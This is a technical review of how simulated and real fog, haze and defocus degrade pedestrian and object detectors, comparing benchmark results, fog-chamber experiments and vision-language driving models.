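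NREC's scoring is stricter about false alarms than the usual pedestrian benchmarks. It averages the detection rate over false-positive rates from 0.001 to 0.1, while the log-average miss rate uses 0.01 to 1 false positives per image. With these cameras, NREC's range, counted per image, is from about one false box every two minutes to three every four seconds. The upper end would be a nuisance on a tractor that stopped for every box, but the lower end is plausible for real work. The benchmark also averages over overlap limits from 0.3 to 0.7, so it gives some credit for roughly placed boxes.

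### The largest losses

In a figure that Koopman republished on his blog, Pezzementi and colleagues show people whose detection by MS-CNN worsened most under moderate blur and haze. For each person, the number of false positives per image that a user must accept to keep detecting them rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

Suppose a worker is detectable at 0.0001 false positives per image, or one false box every 22 minutes at 7.5 images a second. A rise of three orders of magnitude brings three false boxes every four seconds, and a rise of five brings ten in every image. The detector still returns a box around the worker, but its score is below any usable threshold.

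The researchers picked these images for their large changes, so the images are not typical. If haze made almost no difference for 9,990 of the 10,000 people in a test, the ten worst cases could still fill a figure with rises of several orders of magnitude. The figure shows that such failures occur under moderate alterations, which matters for a machine that can kill someone. It doesn't show how often they occur, and the abstract gives no average loss or miss rate that would help estimate this.

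In its strongest claim, the abstract describes catastrophic drops after barely perceptible changes. The figure's rises of three to five orders of magnitude are not evidence for that claim, because the caption calls the blur and haze in these examples moderate.

The size of such a rise depends partly on the test set. The orchard test set has 23,950 images, so one false box in the whole set is a rate of about 0.00004 per image. A rate a hundred thousand times higher is about four false boxes per image, which a detector can easily produce at a low threshold. In the 500 Cityscapes validation images, one false box is a rate of 0.002, and the same rise would require 200 false boxes per image. A tester who repeated the experiment on Cityscapes would probably report smaller rises even if the scores fell just as far. Giving the rates before and after, as the 2018 figure does for each person, avoids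 some of this problem.

Koopman showed related results at a NASA workshop that October. His example used Gaussian blur to imitate an equipment fault. He said defocus and haze were also significant problems but gave no figures for either. These examples are a reason to test current detectors for the same weakness, but they aren't evidence that current detectors have it, because MS-CNN is now a ten-year-old design.

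### Predicting depth-aware results without depth

Pezzementi and colleagues also found that they could sometimes predict a detector's robustness to depth-aware augmentations without stereo data. The natural way to do this is to run the detector on images with simpler effects, such as uniform blur, and use the results to estimate how much performance it would lose with the depth-aware version. If the estimate is good enough, the tester doesn't need a second camera or a program to match the two views and repair the gaps. They can also use the many recordings that have no distance data.

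The abstract gives no figure for the accuracy of the predictions, and its phrase "in some cases" implies that they did not always work. They should work best for defocus with a short lens, where a uniform disc closely approximates the blur on distant people, and less well with a long lens.

Haze is harder because one overlay density is right for only one distance. A tester could estimate each person's distance from the height of their labelled box and set the density to match. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 85 pixels tall suggests a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres. At β = 0.02, that person would keep 45% of their contrast, so the overlay density should be 0.55. This method works for people who stand upright, but an orchard worker crouching to half that height at the same distance would seem to be 80 metres away, and the tester would leave them only 20% of their contrast. Like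 other uniform haze, the method cannot reproduce silhouettes.

How accurate a prediction has to be depends on its purpose. To choose between two detectors, a tester only needs to know which one loses less performance. To state the visibility at which a car must slow down, the tester needs the size of the loss at each distance, and an error of a few percentage points may matter. In either case, it is sensible to run both the simple and the depth-aware augmentation on a smaller set of images with depth maps. If the simple results predict the depth-aware ones there, the tester can use the simple version on similar recordings from the same camera. The check should be repeated for each new detector, since two detectors that respond alike to uniform haze may rely on different parts of the scene.

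*Perception robustness testing at different levels of generality* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2021) is a 34-page article on the same subject in the journal *Field Robotics*, by six of the eight earlier authors and three new colleagues.

### Slight blur on unlabelled recordings

The 2018 measure needs labels, but most driving footage has none. Koopman used a calculation to explain why developers should search that footage for rare problems. Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, developers will see each kind about ten times in a billion miles of test driving, and can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they will see only about 1% of them in the same distance. Fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

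Hologram is a commercial tool that looks for such weak spots without labels. Koopman and Michael Wagner, another author of the 2018 study, founded its maker, Edge Case Research. The software firm Ansys sells Hologram as part of SCADE Vision. The fullest description of the tool is in *Autonomous Safety in Sight* (2020), published in the firm's magazine, Ansys Advantage.

The tool runs the detector on the original video. It then blurs or sharpens each frame slightly, so that a person would still recognise everything in it, runs the detector again and compares the two sets of boxes. Small differences are normal, but a large one marks a weak detection and, according to the magazine, is a warning that the detector may miss a similar object elsewhere. For example, a man beside a light pole might score 0.60 in the original and 0.25 after the blur, while everyone else's score drops by only a few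 hundredths. An analyst would then look for other scenes with people beside poles. Koopman's talk includes one missed person beside a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle.

Here the blur serves as a probe, so it doesn't have to match what a real lens would do. A uniform augmentation is good enough, and it doesn't require a depth map, whose errors could distort the test. However, the result doesn't show how the detector would perform at a particular visibility or with a particular focus error.

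Because the recording is complete, the tool can also use later frames. If the detector finds a stop sign only weakly in a few frames before finding it steadily, an analyst can go back and check what was different in those early frames. They can tag possible causes, such as glare or leaves in the background, and see whether the same problem recurs.

Without labels, however, the tool can only compare the detector's results on the blurred images with its results on the originals. If the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, blurred or not, the comparison cannot reveal the miss. The magazine describes a detector that found pedestrians along a city street but missed a construction worker because its training images had not included his neon yellow vest. Slight blur could expose that weakness only if the detector had found him, or someone dressed like him, at least once. The tool can also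 flag a box that was wrongly drawn on a lane marking and disappears after blurring, so an analyst has to look at the frame to know that nobody was there.

According to Ansys Advantage, labelling one hour of driving takes about 800 hours of work. The magazine also claims that the tool finds detection problems 30 times faster than manual analysis. The speed figure comes from the vendor, and the magazine doesn't describe the comparison behind it. A buyer also needs to know how many of the flagged frames contain real errors and how many real errors the tool overlooks. Running the tool on a labelled dataset with the labels hidden, then comparing its list with the detector's actual misses, would answer both questions.

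## Results on street images since 2019

Detectors lose more of their accuracy on altered street images than on altered everyday photographs. Michaelis and colleagues found this in 2019 when they applied their 15 alterations to the Cityscapes validation images and tested Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design that first proposes regions and then decides what each one contains. Its average precision was 36.4 on the clear images and 12.2 on average over the altered ones, a relative performance under corruption (rPC) of 33%. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, the same design kept 60% of its score.

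Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which is a plausible reason for the gap, but they did not break down the results by object size. Part of the gap comes from the stricter overlap limits in the Cityscapes score. On COCO, another set of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN kept 50% when scored by the same rule as Cityscapes, so the gap under the same scoring rule is 17 percentage points instead of 27. COCO also provides far more training images than the 2,975 in Cityscapes.

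The figure of 12.2 is of limited use for judging pedestrian detection in haze or defocus, because it averages over people, cars, bicycles and other objects, and over fog, blur, noise, snow and compression. Michaelis and colleagues plotted fog and defocus separately but did not print the values. Their most useful figures for haze come from another test, in which the fog density is known.

### Known fog densities and real weather

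Michaelis and colleagues ran the same Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog depends on distance. The last column below is calculated from the haze equation.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Average precision | Share of clear score | Contrast left at 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | unlimited | 36.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 30.2 | 83% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 25.1 | 69% | 70% |
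| 0.02 | 150 m | 18.7 | 51% | 50% |

(The paper's text gives the highest β as 0.2, which would mean a visibility of 15 metres, but its table has 0.02.)

The detector's score fell at almost the same rate as the contrast of an object 35 metres away. With only one detector and three fog densities, this could be a coincidence, and the average certainly hides large differences between near and distant people. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much fog would lower the score of a detector of that generation. In the thickest fog, with a visibility of 150 metres, the detector scored 18.7. This was well above its average of 12.2 across the 15 alterations, so several of those must have lowered the score more than the fog did.

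Michaelis and colleagues measured the effect of real weather by training Faster R-CNN on clear-sky images from BDD100K and testing it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. It scored 27.8 on the clear images, 27.6 on the rainy ones and 23.6 on the snowy ones. A version trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The 0.2-point drop in rain may understate the real loss, because the groups show different people and streets and, as Michaelis and colleagues note, many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads.

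They conclude that robustness to altered images is connected with robustness to natural conditions, mainly because a change in training improved both. The evidence for haze is weak because they counted Foggy Cityscapes among the natural conditions although its fog is computed, and the BDD100K validation set had only 13 foggy images, too few to test.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tests YOLO models, which find all objects in a single pass, as well as Faster R-CNN and DETR, a transformer-based detector. The study trains the detectors on clear BDD100K images and tests them on ACDC, a collection of street images taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. It reports scores for people of 0.46 to 0.58 in fog and snow, and 0.31 to 0.42 in rain and at night. For buses, one series of scores drops from 0.66 in fog to 0.20 in rain and 0.07 at night.

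Fog was therefore one of the milder conditions for pedestrian detection. This doesn't show that fog is harmless, because the result depends on how thick the fog was and how far away the people were. Separating the effect of the weather from the difficulty of the scenes would also require images of the same people in clear air.

### Fog or defocus

Two recent methods have scores for both effects at every severity on Cityscapes. Both aim to keep a detector working on images unlike those in its training data. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) introduced Cauvis, which uses DINOv2, a large image network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. *GIFT* (2026) introduced a newer method and compared it with Cauvis:

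| Severity | Defocus, GIFT | Defocus, Cauvis | Fog, GIFT | Fog, Cauvis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9 | 50.9 | 60.4 | 51.2 |
| 2 | 57.3 | 49.9 | 59.7 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 41.6 | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 35.2 | 57.5 | 48.8 |
| 5 | 36.7 | 29.4 | 55.0 | 45.7 |

Over all 15 alterations, GIFT averaged 43.5 and Cauvis 35.6. Both are far above the 2019 score of 12.2, but the scores may use different overlap limits, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Comparisons within the table are more reliable. At severity 1, fog and defocus give almost the same scores. From severity 1 to 5, defocus lowers GIFT's score by 38% and Cauvis's by 42%, while fog lowers them by only 9% and 11%.

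Grounding DINO, a vision-language detector that looks for objects a user names in words, shows a similar difference between fog and defocus on COCO photographs. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) describes a way to adjust such detectors while they run. With this adjustment, Grounding DINO scored 48.2 in fog and 20.6 with defocus.

These tests use the fog from Common Corruptions, which ignores distance, so they don't show that current detectors can cope with real fog. Michaelis and colleagues observed that this synthetic fog leaves local structure intact. In their tests on PASCAL VOC, detectors even tended to do slightly better under the alterations that changed pixel values more.

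Fog that depends on distance could produce a different ranking. Such fog halved the 2019 detector's score at β = 0.02, but that detector was much weaker than GIFT or Cauvis, so the loss could come from the detector's weakness, the fog or both. Running a current detector on both Foggy Cityscapes and the uniform fog would separate the two explanations.

### The same detector with different training

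Infrared images provide a counterexample to the idea that defocus is always worse. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, used LLVIP, a surveillance dataset in which the labels mark only pedestrians. They applied 14 of the 15 alterations at severity 5 to its 3,463 infrared test images and ran three versions of Faster R-CNN. The first had learned only from colour photographs. For the second, they trained the final detection layers on infrared images and left the rest of the network unchanged. For the third, they retrained the whole network on infrared images. The scores are average precision for pedestrians at 50% overlap:

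| Training on infrared images | Clear | Defocus | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 47.9 | 59.6 |
| Final layers only | 91.8 | 84.3 | 87.1 |
| Whole network | 93.7 | 80.5 | 50.9 |

The first two versions lost more to defocus than to fog, as the recent detectors did on Cityscapes. The fully retrained version lost 43 points to fog and 13 to defocus. The three versions share one design and were tested on the same pedestrians, so which effect does more harm depends on training as well as on the images. The fog score for the fully retrained version has a spread of about 10 points either way, but the gap between its fog and defocus losses is 30 points.

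Low contrast is the likely cause. When Medeiros and colleagues reduced the contrast directly, the fully retrained detector scored zero, while the version with only its final layers retrained scored 51.5. Full retraining probably made the detector depend on the strong contrast between a warm body and a cool background, a difference that fog also reduces.

These fog scores are best read as a test of contrast. A thermal camera records heat instead of reflected daylight, so adding a pale, cloudy pattern to its images imitates real fog poorly. Defocus is more realistic because an infrared lens can also lose focus.

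Medeiros and colleagues also altered images from FLIR, an infrared dataset from a camera on the front of a car. Severity 5 was too strong for these smaller, already compressed images, so the researchers recommend a maximum of severity 2. A pedestrian result at severity 5 on LLVIP therefore cannot be compared directly with one on FLIR, even though the same program altered both sets of images.

### Counting people in crowds

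The largest published effect of defocus on programs that find or count people comes from crowd counting. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) ran 26 counting models on 2,432 labelled images with 23 alterations at three severities. Far-field defocus, which blurs distant parts of a scene more than near ones, did the most damage, raising the counting error by an average of 18% at the lowest severity and 182% at the highest. Overexposure came second, and haze that depends on distance came third. Averaged over the three severities, defocus raised the error by 99% and haze by 84%.

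A rise of 182% means that the error almost triples. In one of the four datasets, the average image shows 124 people, and half the models miscounted by less than about 8 people per clear image. If an error of 8 people rose by 182%, it would become 23 people, or 18% of the crowd instead of 6%. The rise can exceed 100% because a counting error has no upper limit, whereas a detector can lose at most all of its average precision.

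Counting also differs from detection because its errors can cancel out. If a program misses 10 of 100 people and counts 10 bags as people, its total is correct. A pedestrian detector with the same errors would have a miss rate of 10% and 10 false boxes. Most of the 26 models do not return a position for each person. Fifteen estimate the density of people in each part of the image and add up the results, and two estimate the total directly from the image.

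The scenes also differ, because people in a dense crowd appear mostly as heads a few pixels wide. Hasan and Peng set the blur in proportion to the distance between neighbouring heads. At the highest severity, it was 15% of that distance, or about 2.6 pixels in the dataset with the most tightly packed heads. A blur this small would hardly affect a pedestrian 300 pixels tall, but it can merge two heads into one. The study is therefore good evidence that slight defocus harms programs that depend on very small details, but it does little to show how many pedestrians a car would miss.

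The severity of the haze is harder to interpret. Hasan and Peng give β as 0.18, 0.32 and 0.55. If these were per metre, even the lightest haze would reduce visibility to 17 metres, so they probably use a relative depth scale. They also found that the models ranked almost the same under haze as under lens flare, with a correlation of 0.94. Flare originates in the camera but also lowers contrast, so a poor result in haze may reflect a general weakness with low-contrast images.

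Many cameras run their networks with 8-bit numbers to save time and power, so Hasan and Peng repeated the tests in this form. The effect of far-field defocus changed by a median of 6 percentage points, the most of any alteration, and the effect of haze changed by 4. Across all the alterations, 8-bit numbers made some models more robust and others less, so there is no simple correction. A developer should test a pedestrian detector in the form that will run in the car.

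### Distance and size

Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how distance affects detection. They tested five detectors on a stop sign as a car approached it at 30 miles per hour in CARLA, a driving simulator. The detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR. The researchers averaged the detectors' scores at each distance. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the distance it would need to stop comfortably on a dry road.

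One study varied fog, rain, cloud and two sun angles at three levels each and combined them with four degrees of obstruction, giving 972 scenarios. Among the weather settings, fog and low sun mattered most. YOLOv8's average score for the sign fell as the fog setting rose from 0% to 33% and 67%, whether or not something blocked part of the view. All the effects were stronger at greater distances, as the haze equation predicts.

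A parked ambulance hiding part of the sign also delayed detection. In clear weather, the average score passed 0.75 only once the car was less than 13.6 metres away. With fog, rain, heavy cloud and darkness added, this distance was 11 to 12 metres. In these two scenarios, the ambulance alone made detection far too late, and the bad weather delayed it by only about two metres more.

These distances do not apply to pedestrians. A stop sign is red, rigid and always the same shape, while a person may wear grey and stand side-on behind a parked car. CARLA's fog percentages also have no stated equivalent in visibility. Measuring the same distances for pedestrians would be valuable, because it would relate the detector's performance to whether the car can stop in time.

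The other evidence on size is less direct. The loss on Cityscapes and the damage that slight blur does to crowd counts are both consistent with small objects being affected more. But the ACDC results show that other factors matter too, since the score for buses collapsed at night even though a bus is much larger than a person. Buses are also much rarer than people in street images, so detectors have fewer examples to learn from and the scores for buses are less certain. None of these studies grouped labelled pedestrians by height in pixels, which would be the simplest way to determine the effect of size.

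### Missed people and misplaced boxes

A lower average precision could mean that the detector missed people, drew their boxes less accurately or ranked false boxes above correct ones. The evidence points mainly to missed people. Four of Hasan and Peng's counting models mark a position for each person. Averaged over all the alterations, the share of people these models found fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the share of their marks that were correct fell by only 1.3 points.

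*FogDrive* (2026) is a synthetic driving dataset that pairs each foggy image with a clear version. Its test used 7,188 images at each of three fog densities: light, moderate and dense. In dense fog, a detector trained on foggy images found more than twice as many of the labelled objects as one trained on clear images, and a larger share of its boxes were correct. The detector trained on clear images had missed many objects that were still detectable. The result covers all labelled objects together, so the figure for pedestrians could be higher or lower.

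The infrared results are also consistent with this, because any box with at least 50% overlap counts as correct in their scoring. Small shifts in box position can therefore hardly explain why the fully retrained detector's score fell from 93.7 to 50.9 in fog. The detector must have missed many pedestrians, placed their boxes far off or given them lower confidence scores than false boxes.

This agrees with the drone tests in *AegisBench*, where most of the remaining boxes were accurately placed, and with the lens-blur experiments on COCO, where placement errors fell slightly. A slightly misplaced box can still matter to a car that estimates a person's distance from the height of the box. But failing to detect a person is the more serious problem when the car is deciding whether to brake at all.

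### Models that answer questions

Some driving systems now use vision-language models that answer questions about the street in words. Mammen and colleagues tested five of them on 1,117 questions about images from several cameras around a car, including whether an object was present and how many there were. Their fog, which is patchy but whose density does not depend on distance, lowered the accuracy of four models by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The accuracy of the fifth, DriveFusionQA-4B, rose by 2.4 points.

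| Model | Clear | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 40.6% | 41.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 47.4% | 44.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

The tasks are too different to compare these losses with the 2019 detector's larger ones. The models answered at most half of the questions correctly even in clear images, so they had less accuracy to lose. They can also sometimes guess an answer from the question's wording, without seeing the object it asks about. A model that correctly answers that there are pedestrians at a crossing may still have missed the one stepping into the road.

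Image degradation sometimes affected the models' uncertainty scores more than their accuracy. Mammen and colleagues measured how well an uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For Qwen3.5-9B, this measure fell from 67.0 to 61.9 in fog, while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. A car that relied on such a score to detect poor camera images would therefore get a less reliable warning in those conditions. Motion blur smears the image in one direction, so these results don't show how the models would handle defocus either.

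### Does higher clean accuracy help?

Developers usually choose between detectors by their scores on clear images, so it matters whether those scores predict performance in haze and defocus. Michaelis and colleagues found that it depends on what makes the detector better. On COCO, they improved Faster R-CNN by giving it a stronger backbone, the part of the network that extracts patterns from the image. They also tested Cascade R-CNN, which instead refines its boxes in several steps. The two detectors had almost the same clear score, but the one with the stronger backbone did better on altered images:

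| Detector | Clear | Altered | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, basic backbone | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, stronger backbone | 40.1 | 22.3 | 56% |
| Cascade R-CNN, basic backbone | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |

They suggest that later stages cannot recover information the backbone has already lost. This makes sense, but they found that blur did not follow the same pattern as the other alterations, so a stronger backbone may not bring the same gain with defocus.

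Later results on Cityscapes also favour strong backbones. Over the 15 alterations, Cauvis averaged 13.8 points more than the method in *Object-Aware Domain Generalization for Object Detection* (2023), which was designed for robustness, and 6.3 points more than Faster R-CNN with a DINOv2 backbone. With that backbone, Faster R-CNN therefore beat the specialised method by about 7.5 points. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reports that, among detectors such as YOLO-World, GLIP and Grounding DINO, those that did better on clear images generally kept a larger share of their scores on altered ones. YOLO-World did best on altered Cityscapes images.

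Two of the other studies disagree. In the infrared tests, retraining the whole network gave a better score on clear images than retraining only the final layers (93.7 against 91.8), but a much worse average score across the alterations (56.4 against 71.0). Hasan and Peng conclude that accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict accuracy on altered ones. In three of their four datasets, the model with the smallest error on clean images was not the best on altered images.

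The conflict with the crowd-counting study is smaller than it seems. On ShanghaiTech A, one of the datasets, the 26 models' rankings by published error on clean and altered images have a correlation of about 0.85. The three worst models on clean images were also the three worst on altered ones, in the same order. But P2PNet ranked seventh on clean images and eighteenth on altered ones. Accuracy on clean images can therefore help a developer rule out weak models, but it is a poor way to choose between the good ones.

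The infrared result is harder to reconcile, because the two versions share the same design and differ only in how much of the network Medeiros and colleagues retrained. A developer who adapts a pedestrian detector to a new camera might see its score on clear images rise by two points and release it without knowing that it now misses far more people in low-contrast images. Repeating the haze and defocus tests after each round of training would show this loss.

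## Do simulated haze and defocus predict real failures?

Researchers ask three questions about simulated haze and defocus: whether the altered image looks like a real photograph, whether the detector loses as much performance on it as it would in the real condition, and whether the detector fails on the same people or ranks the same against other detectors. Testers base their decisions on the size of the loss, the individual failures and the ranking, rather than on how realistic the image looks.

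A simulation can predict one aspect of real failures correctly and another incorrectly. Suppose real haze makes a detector miss 50 of 1,000 people, and simulated haze also makes it miss 50, but only 20 people are missed in both. The simulated loss is right, so a tester could use it to decide when the car must slow down. But a developer looking for a common cause among the 50 simulated failures would be studying 30 people whom the detector finds in real haze. If simulated haze instead caused twice the real loss for every detector, the losses would be wrong, but the detector with the smallest loss would be the same.

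### How realistic the images look

Appearance is easiest to check because it only requires viewers. For *Into the Fog* (2024), a study of programs that follow several objects through video, 48 people compared real foggy photographs with fog simulated by the study's method and by earlier ones. They rated the new method's even fog 29% more realistic than earlier simulations, and its patchy fog 12% more realistic. In videos, they found patchy fog more realistic than even fog, which reversed the result for still images. A detector that processes one frame at a time receives the same pixels whether the frame is shown alone or in a video, so this preference can't show which simulated fog reduces detection as much as real fog does.

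*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) therefore tested appearance and detection separately. Viewers preferred its fog to that of an earlier dataset, especially in the sky and the distance. A better sky makes a picture more convincing, but it may not make the picture a better test of pedestrian detection, because pedestrians don't appear in the sky.

Experiments on removing fog show more directly that better image quality does not always mean better detection. *FogDrive* compared three dehazing programs by how closely their output resembled the clear original and by how well a detector worked on it. The dark channel prior, an older method that strongly raises contrast, scored below the other two programs and even the untreated foggy image on a common measure of structural similarity, but it was best or joint best for detection at every fog density.

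Matching image statistics has the same limitation. Hasan and Peng adjusted their simulated rain and snow until two measured properties of each fell within the range for real weather images. They point out that this doesn't show whether models would rank the same way in real weather. Checking how the images look still helps catch obvious mistakes, such as bluish fog or halos around people.

### Pedestrians in real and computed fog

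Segonne and Duthon (2023) report the most relevant experiment for pedestrian detection in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*. They built a street scene with a car, trees, traffic signs and a crossing in a fog chamber run by Cerema in Clermont-Ferrand, France. One hundred people walked the same route in clear air and in fog with a target visibility of 23 metres. Some carried small objects, such as a backpack, and others carried large ones, such as a snowboard or an open umbrella.

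A stereo camera recorded the walks and supplied the depth maps. Segonne and Duthon used the standard haze equation to add fog to every twentieth image from the clear walks. They ran YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, on the clear images, the images with real fog and the images with computed fog. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision, with a minimum overlap of 70%. Computed fog has two values because they simulated it once with the target visibility and once with the visibility measured during the real fog tests.

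| Object carried | Clear air | Real fog | Computed fog | Loss in real fog | Loss in computed fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that changes the outline | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.10 | 0.14–0.15 |
| Small | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.08 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Large | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13–0.14 |
| All people | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.09 | 0.14–0.15 |

Simulated fog lowered detection scores more than real fog did. According to the abstract, real and simulated results differ by less than 10%, but the differences in the table reach 13.1% for individual groups. These percentages also compare whole scores, whereas a tester wants to know how much fog lowers the score. The simulated drop was about 60% too large for all people and about twice the real drop for people with small objects. The three groups ranked in the same order in real and simulated fog, so the simulated images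 correctly showed that large objects make people harder to detect.

The direction of the error is surprising, because leaving blur and sensor noise out of the equation should have made people easier to detect in computed fog. Something else must have outweighed these omissions. Segonne and Duthon suspect their estimate of the airlight, which they based on the brightest 10% of pixels. A poor estimate can explain only part of the difference, because the airlight doesn't affect how much the equation reduces the contrast between a person and a wall at the same distance. The camera's automatic processing may also have increased the contrast in the real fog.

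The labels could have contributed too. Annotators labelled the medium-fog images by looking at the foggy pictures, and produced 113,630 labelled images, compared with 119,772 in clear air. If they skipped people they could barely see, detection in real fog would seem easier than it was. But people reportedly stayed visible to the back of the scene, so this effect was probably small.

Assuming slightly thinner fog may not correct the error. Real-fog images taken at a visibility of 19 to 21 metres scored 0.50, the same as the computed fog, while those taken at 23 metres scored 0.59. This suggests that the computed fog acted like real fog with a few metres less visibility. However, the two simulations differed by more than a metre of visibility on average, and their scores differed by only 0.01. The larger differences in the real fog may therefore partly reflect who was walking, and where, when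 the visibility changed.

The chamber's size limits how far the results apply to streets. Fog has to be very thick to have much effect over 18 metres. A visibility of 23 metres corresponds to a β of 0.13 per metre, more than twice the highest value in Foggy Cityscapes. At that visibility, a person at the back of the scene keeps about 10% of their contrast, as would someone 117 metres away at a visibility of 150 metres. But that more distant person would cover only about a fortieth as many pixels, so the chamber results reveal little about how well detectors find people who are both faint and small.

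In thicker fog, with a visibility of 10 metres, Segonne and Duthon could not compare the simulation with real fog. The score in real fog fell to 0.08, and people disappeared from the ordinary images halfway down the scene, so annotators had to label them with a thermal camera. Mehra's *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation* (2025) shows a similar case from the same chamber, in which a program missed a person and a car in visible light but found both in short-wave infrared. A failure in simulated fog therefore applies only to the kind of camera simulated.

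Fogs with different droplet sizes can also have the same visibility. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used Cerema's chamber to produce fog with a mean droplet diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres, at visibilities from 10 to 60 metres, with three pedestrian mannequins in the scene. The standard equation gives the same result for both droplet sizes if β is the same. Repeating the 2023 comparison with each size would show whether droplet size affects a detector's performance.

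Future comparisons could use far fewer images. Segonne and Duthon found that one image a second was enough for a stable score, but they needed at least 15 different people to keep the score's typical variation below 10%. With two people, the variation was around 30%.

### Rankings on real foggy roads

To choose between detectors, a tester needs to know whether the ones that do well on altered images also do well in real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied this for networks that label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. All the networks had learned from Cityscapes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 Common Corruptions at severity 3, then on the ACDC images of real fog, rain, snow and night. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores:

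| Altered images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 alterations | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that altered images are a reliable proxy for comparing average performance, but not for every individual condition. Fog is one exception. Scores in simulated fog and real fog have a correlation of 0.35, so the simulated-fog scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the real-fog scores.

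Even this correlation may overstate how well computed fog stands in for real fog, because Agnihotri and colleagues compared the networks' scores rather than how much each score dropped from its value on clear images. A network that is better in general will usually score higher on both sets, which raises the correlation even if computed fog doesn't help predict the effect of real fog. Comparing the drops would remove much of this effect.

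The frost alteration predicted the effect of real fog on the networks better than the fog alteration did, so an alteration's name does not show which real condition it predicts. The frost alteration lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the image, which may hide detail in a way that affects the networks as real fog does. The result could also be partly luck.

The fog in this study does not vary with distance, so the weak correlation does not apply to depth-aware fog. Running the same networks on Foggy Cityscapes and comparing the results with those on ACDC's fog images would show whether depth improves the prediction. Both datasets already have labels, so the experiment would take little work.

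Small collections of real fog images make detector rankings uncertain. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets, has only 101 images. If a set that size contained 300 people and a detector missed 20% of them, the standard error of the miss rate would be 2.3 percentage points, too large to separate two similar detectors reliably. The Seeing Through Fog dataset includes recordings from both roads and a fog chamber, so it could help show whether chamber results apply on roads.

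### Computed and real haze from drones

The largest direct comparison of detectors covers vehicles but not pedestrians. In *HazyDet*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled cars, trucks and buses in 11,000 drone images with computed haze and 600 taken in real fog. They drew β at random for each computed image, with an average of about 0.045 per metre, or a visibility of 67 metres. They estimated depth with a network chosen partly through a survey of 280 people. The real and computed images show different scenes, so nobody can check whether a detector misses the same vehicle in both.

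A version of Faster R-CNN trained only on clear drone images had an average precision of 39.5 in computed haze and 21.5 in real haze. This 18-point gap cannot be attributed to the simulation without clear images of the same places, because the vehicles in the real images might be smaller, the fog thicker or the places less familiar to the detector. If the simulation did cause the gap, the computed haze was far too mild, the opposite of what happened in the fog chamber.

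The rankings agree much better. Feng and colleagues tested 20 detectors on both computed and real haze, and the rank correlation calculated from their table is 0.90. They take the similar trends as validation of the dataset. However, 17 of these detectors had been trained on computed haze and then on 400 real hazy images. The correlation for those 17 is 0.96, which shows that designs that learn well from computed haze also learn well from real haze. It does not show that a test on computed haze can rank detectors that were not trained on haze.

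Two detectors designed for bad weather, IA-YOLO and TogetherNet, kept their own training procedures. They ranked 15th and 13th in simulated haze, but 19th and 18th in real haze. Training on real images alone raised the score of VFNet, another detector in the comparison, from 25.6 to 35.6 in real haze. A reader cannot tell from a detector's score in simulated haze whether it has had that training.

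Feng and colleagues also tried nine dehazing programs in front of the Faster R-CNN trained on clear images. Eight of them raised its score in computed haze, by an average of 2.9 points. In real haze the same eight raised it by an average of only 0.6 points, and two of them lowered it. The dark channel prior raised the score by 4.5 points in computed haze but lowered it by 0.9 in real haze, probably because it reverses the haze equation, which describes computed haze exactly but real haze only approximately.

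RIDCP was the best program in both tests, with gains of 5.3 points on the computed images and 2.7 on the real ones. A developer who used only the computed images would have picked the right program but expected about twice the actual benefit.

### Defocus in software and in real lenses

For defocus, the best-known validation compares one simulation with another. Kar and colleagues defocused 200 images with detailed depth labels in two ways, using their own layered program and Adobe After Effects, commercial software for photorealistic effects. They then ran a network that estimates surface normals, the direction each visible surface faces, on both versions. Its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80 across images. Errors under the uniform defocus from Common Corruptions correlated less well with those under After Effects, as did errors under random noise, the control.

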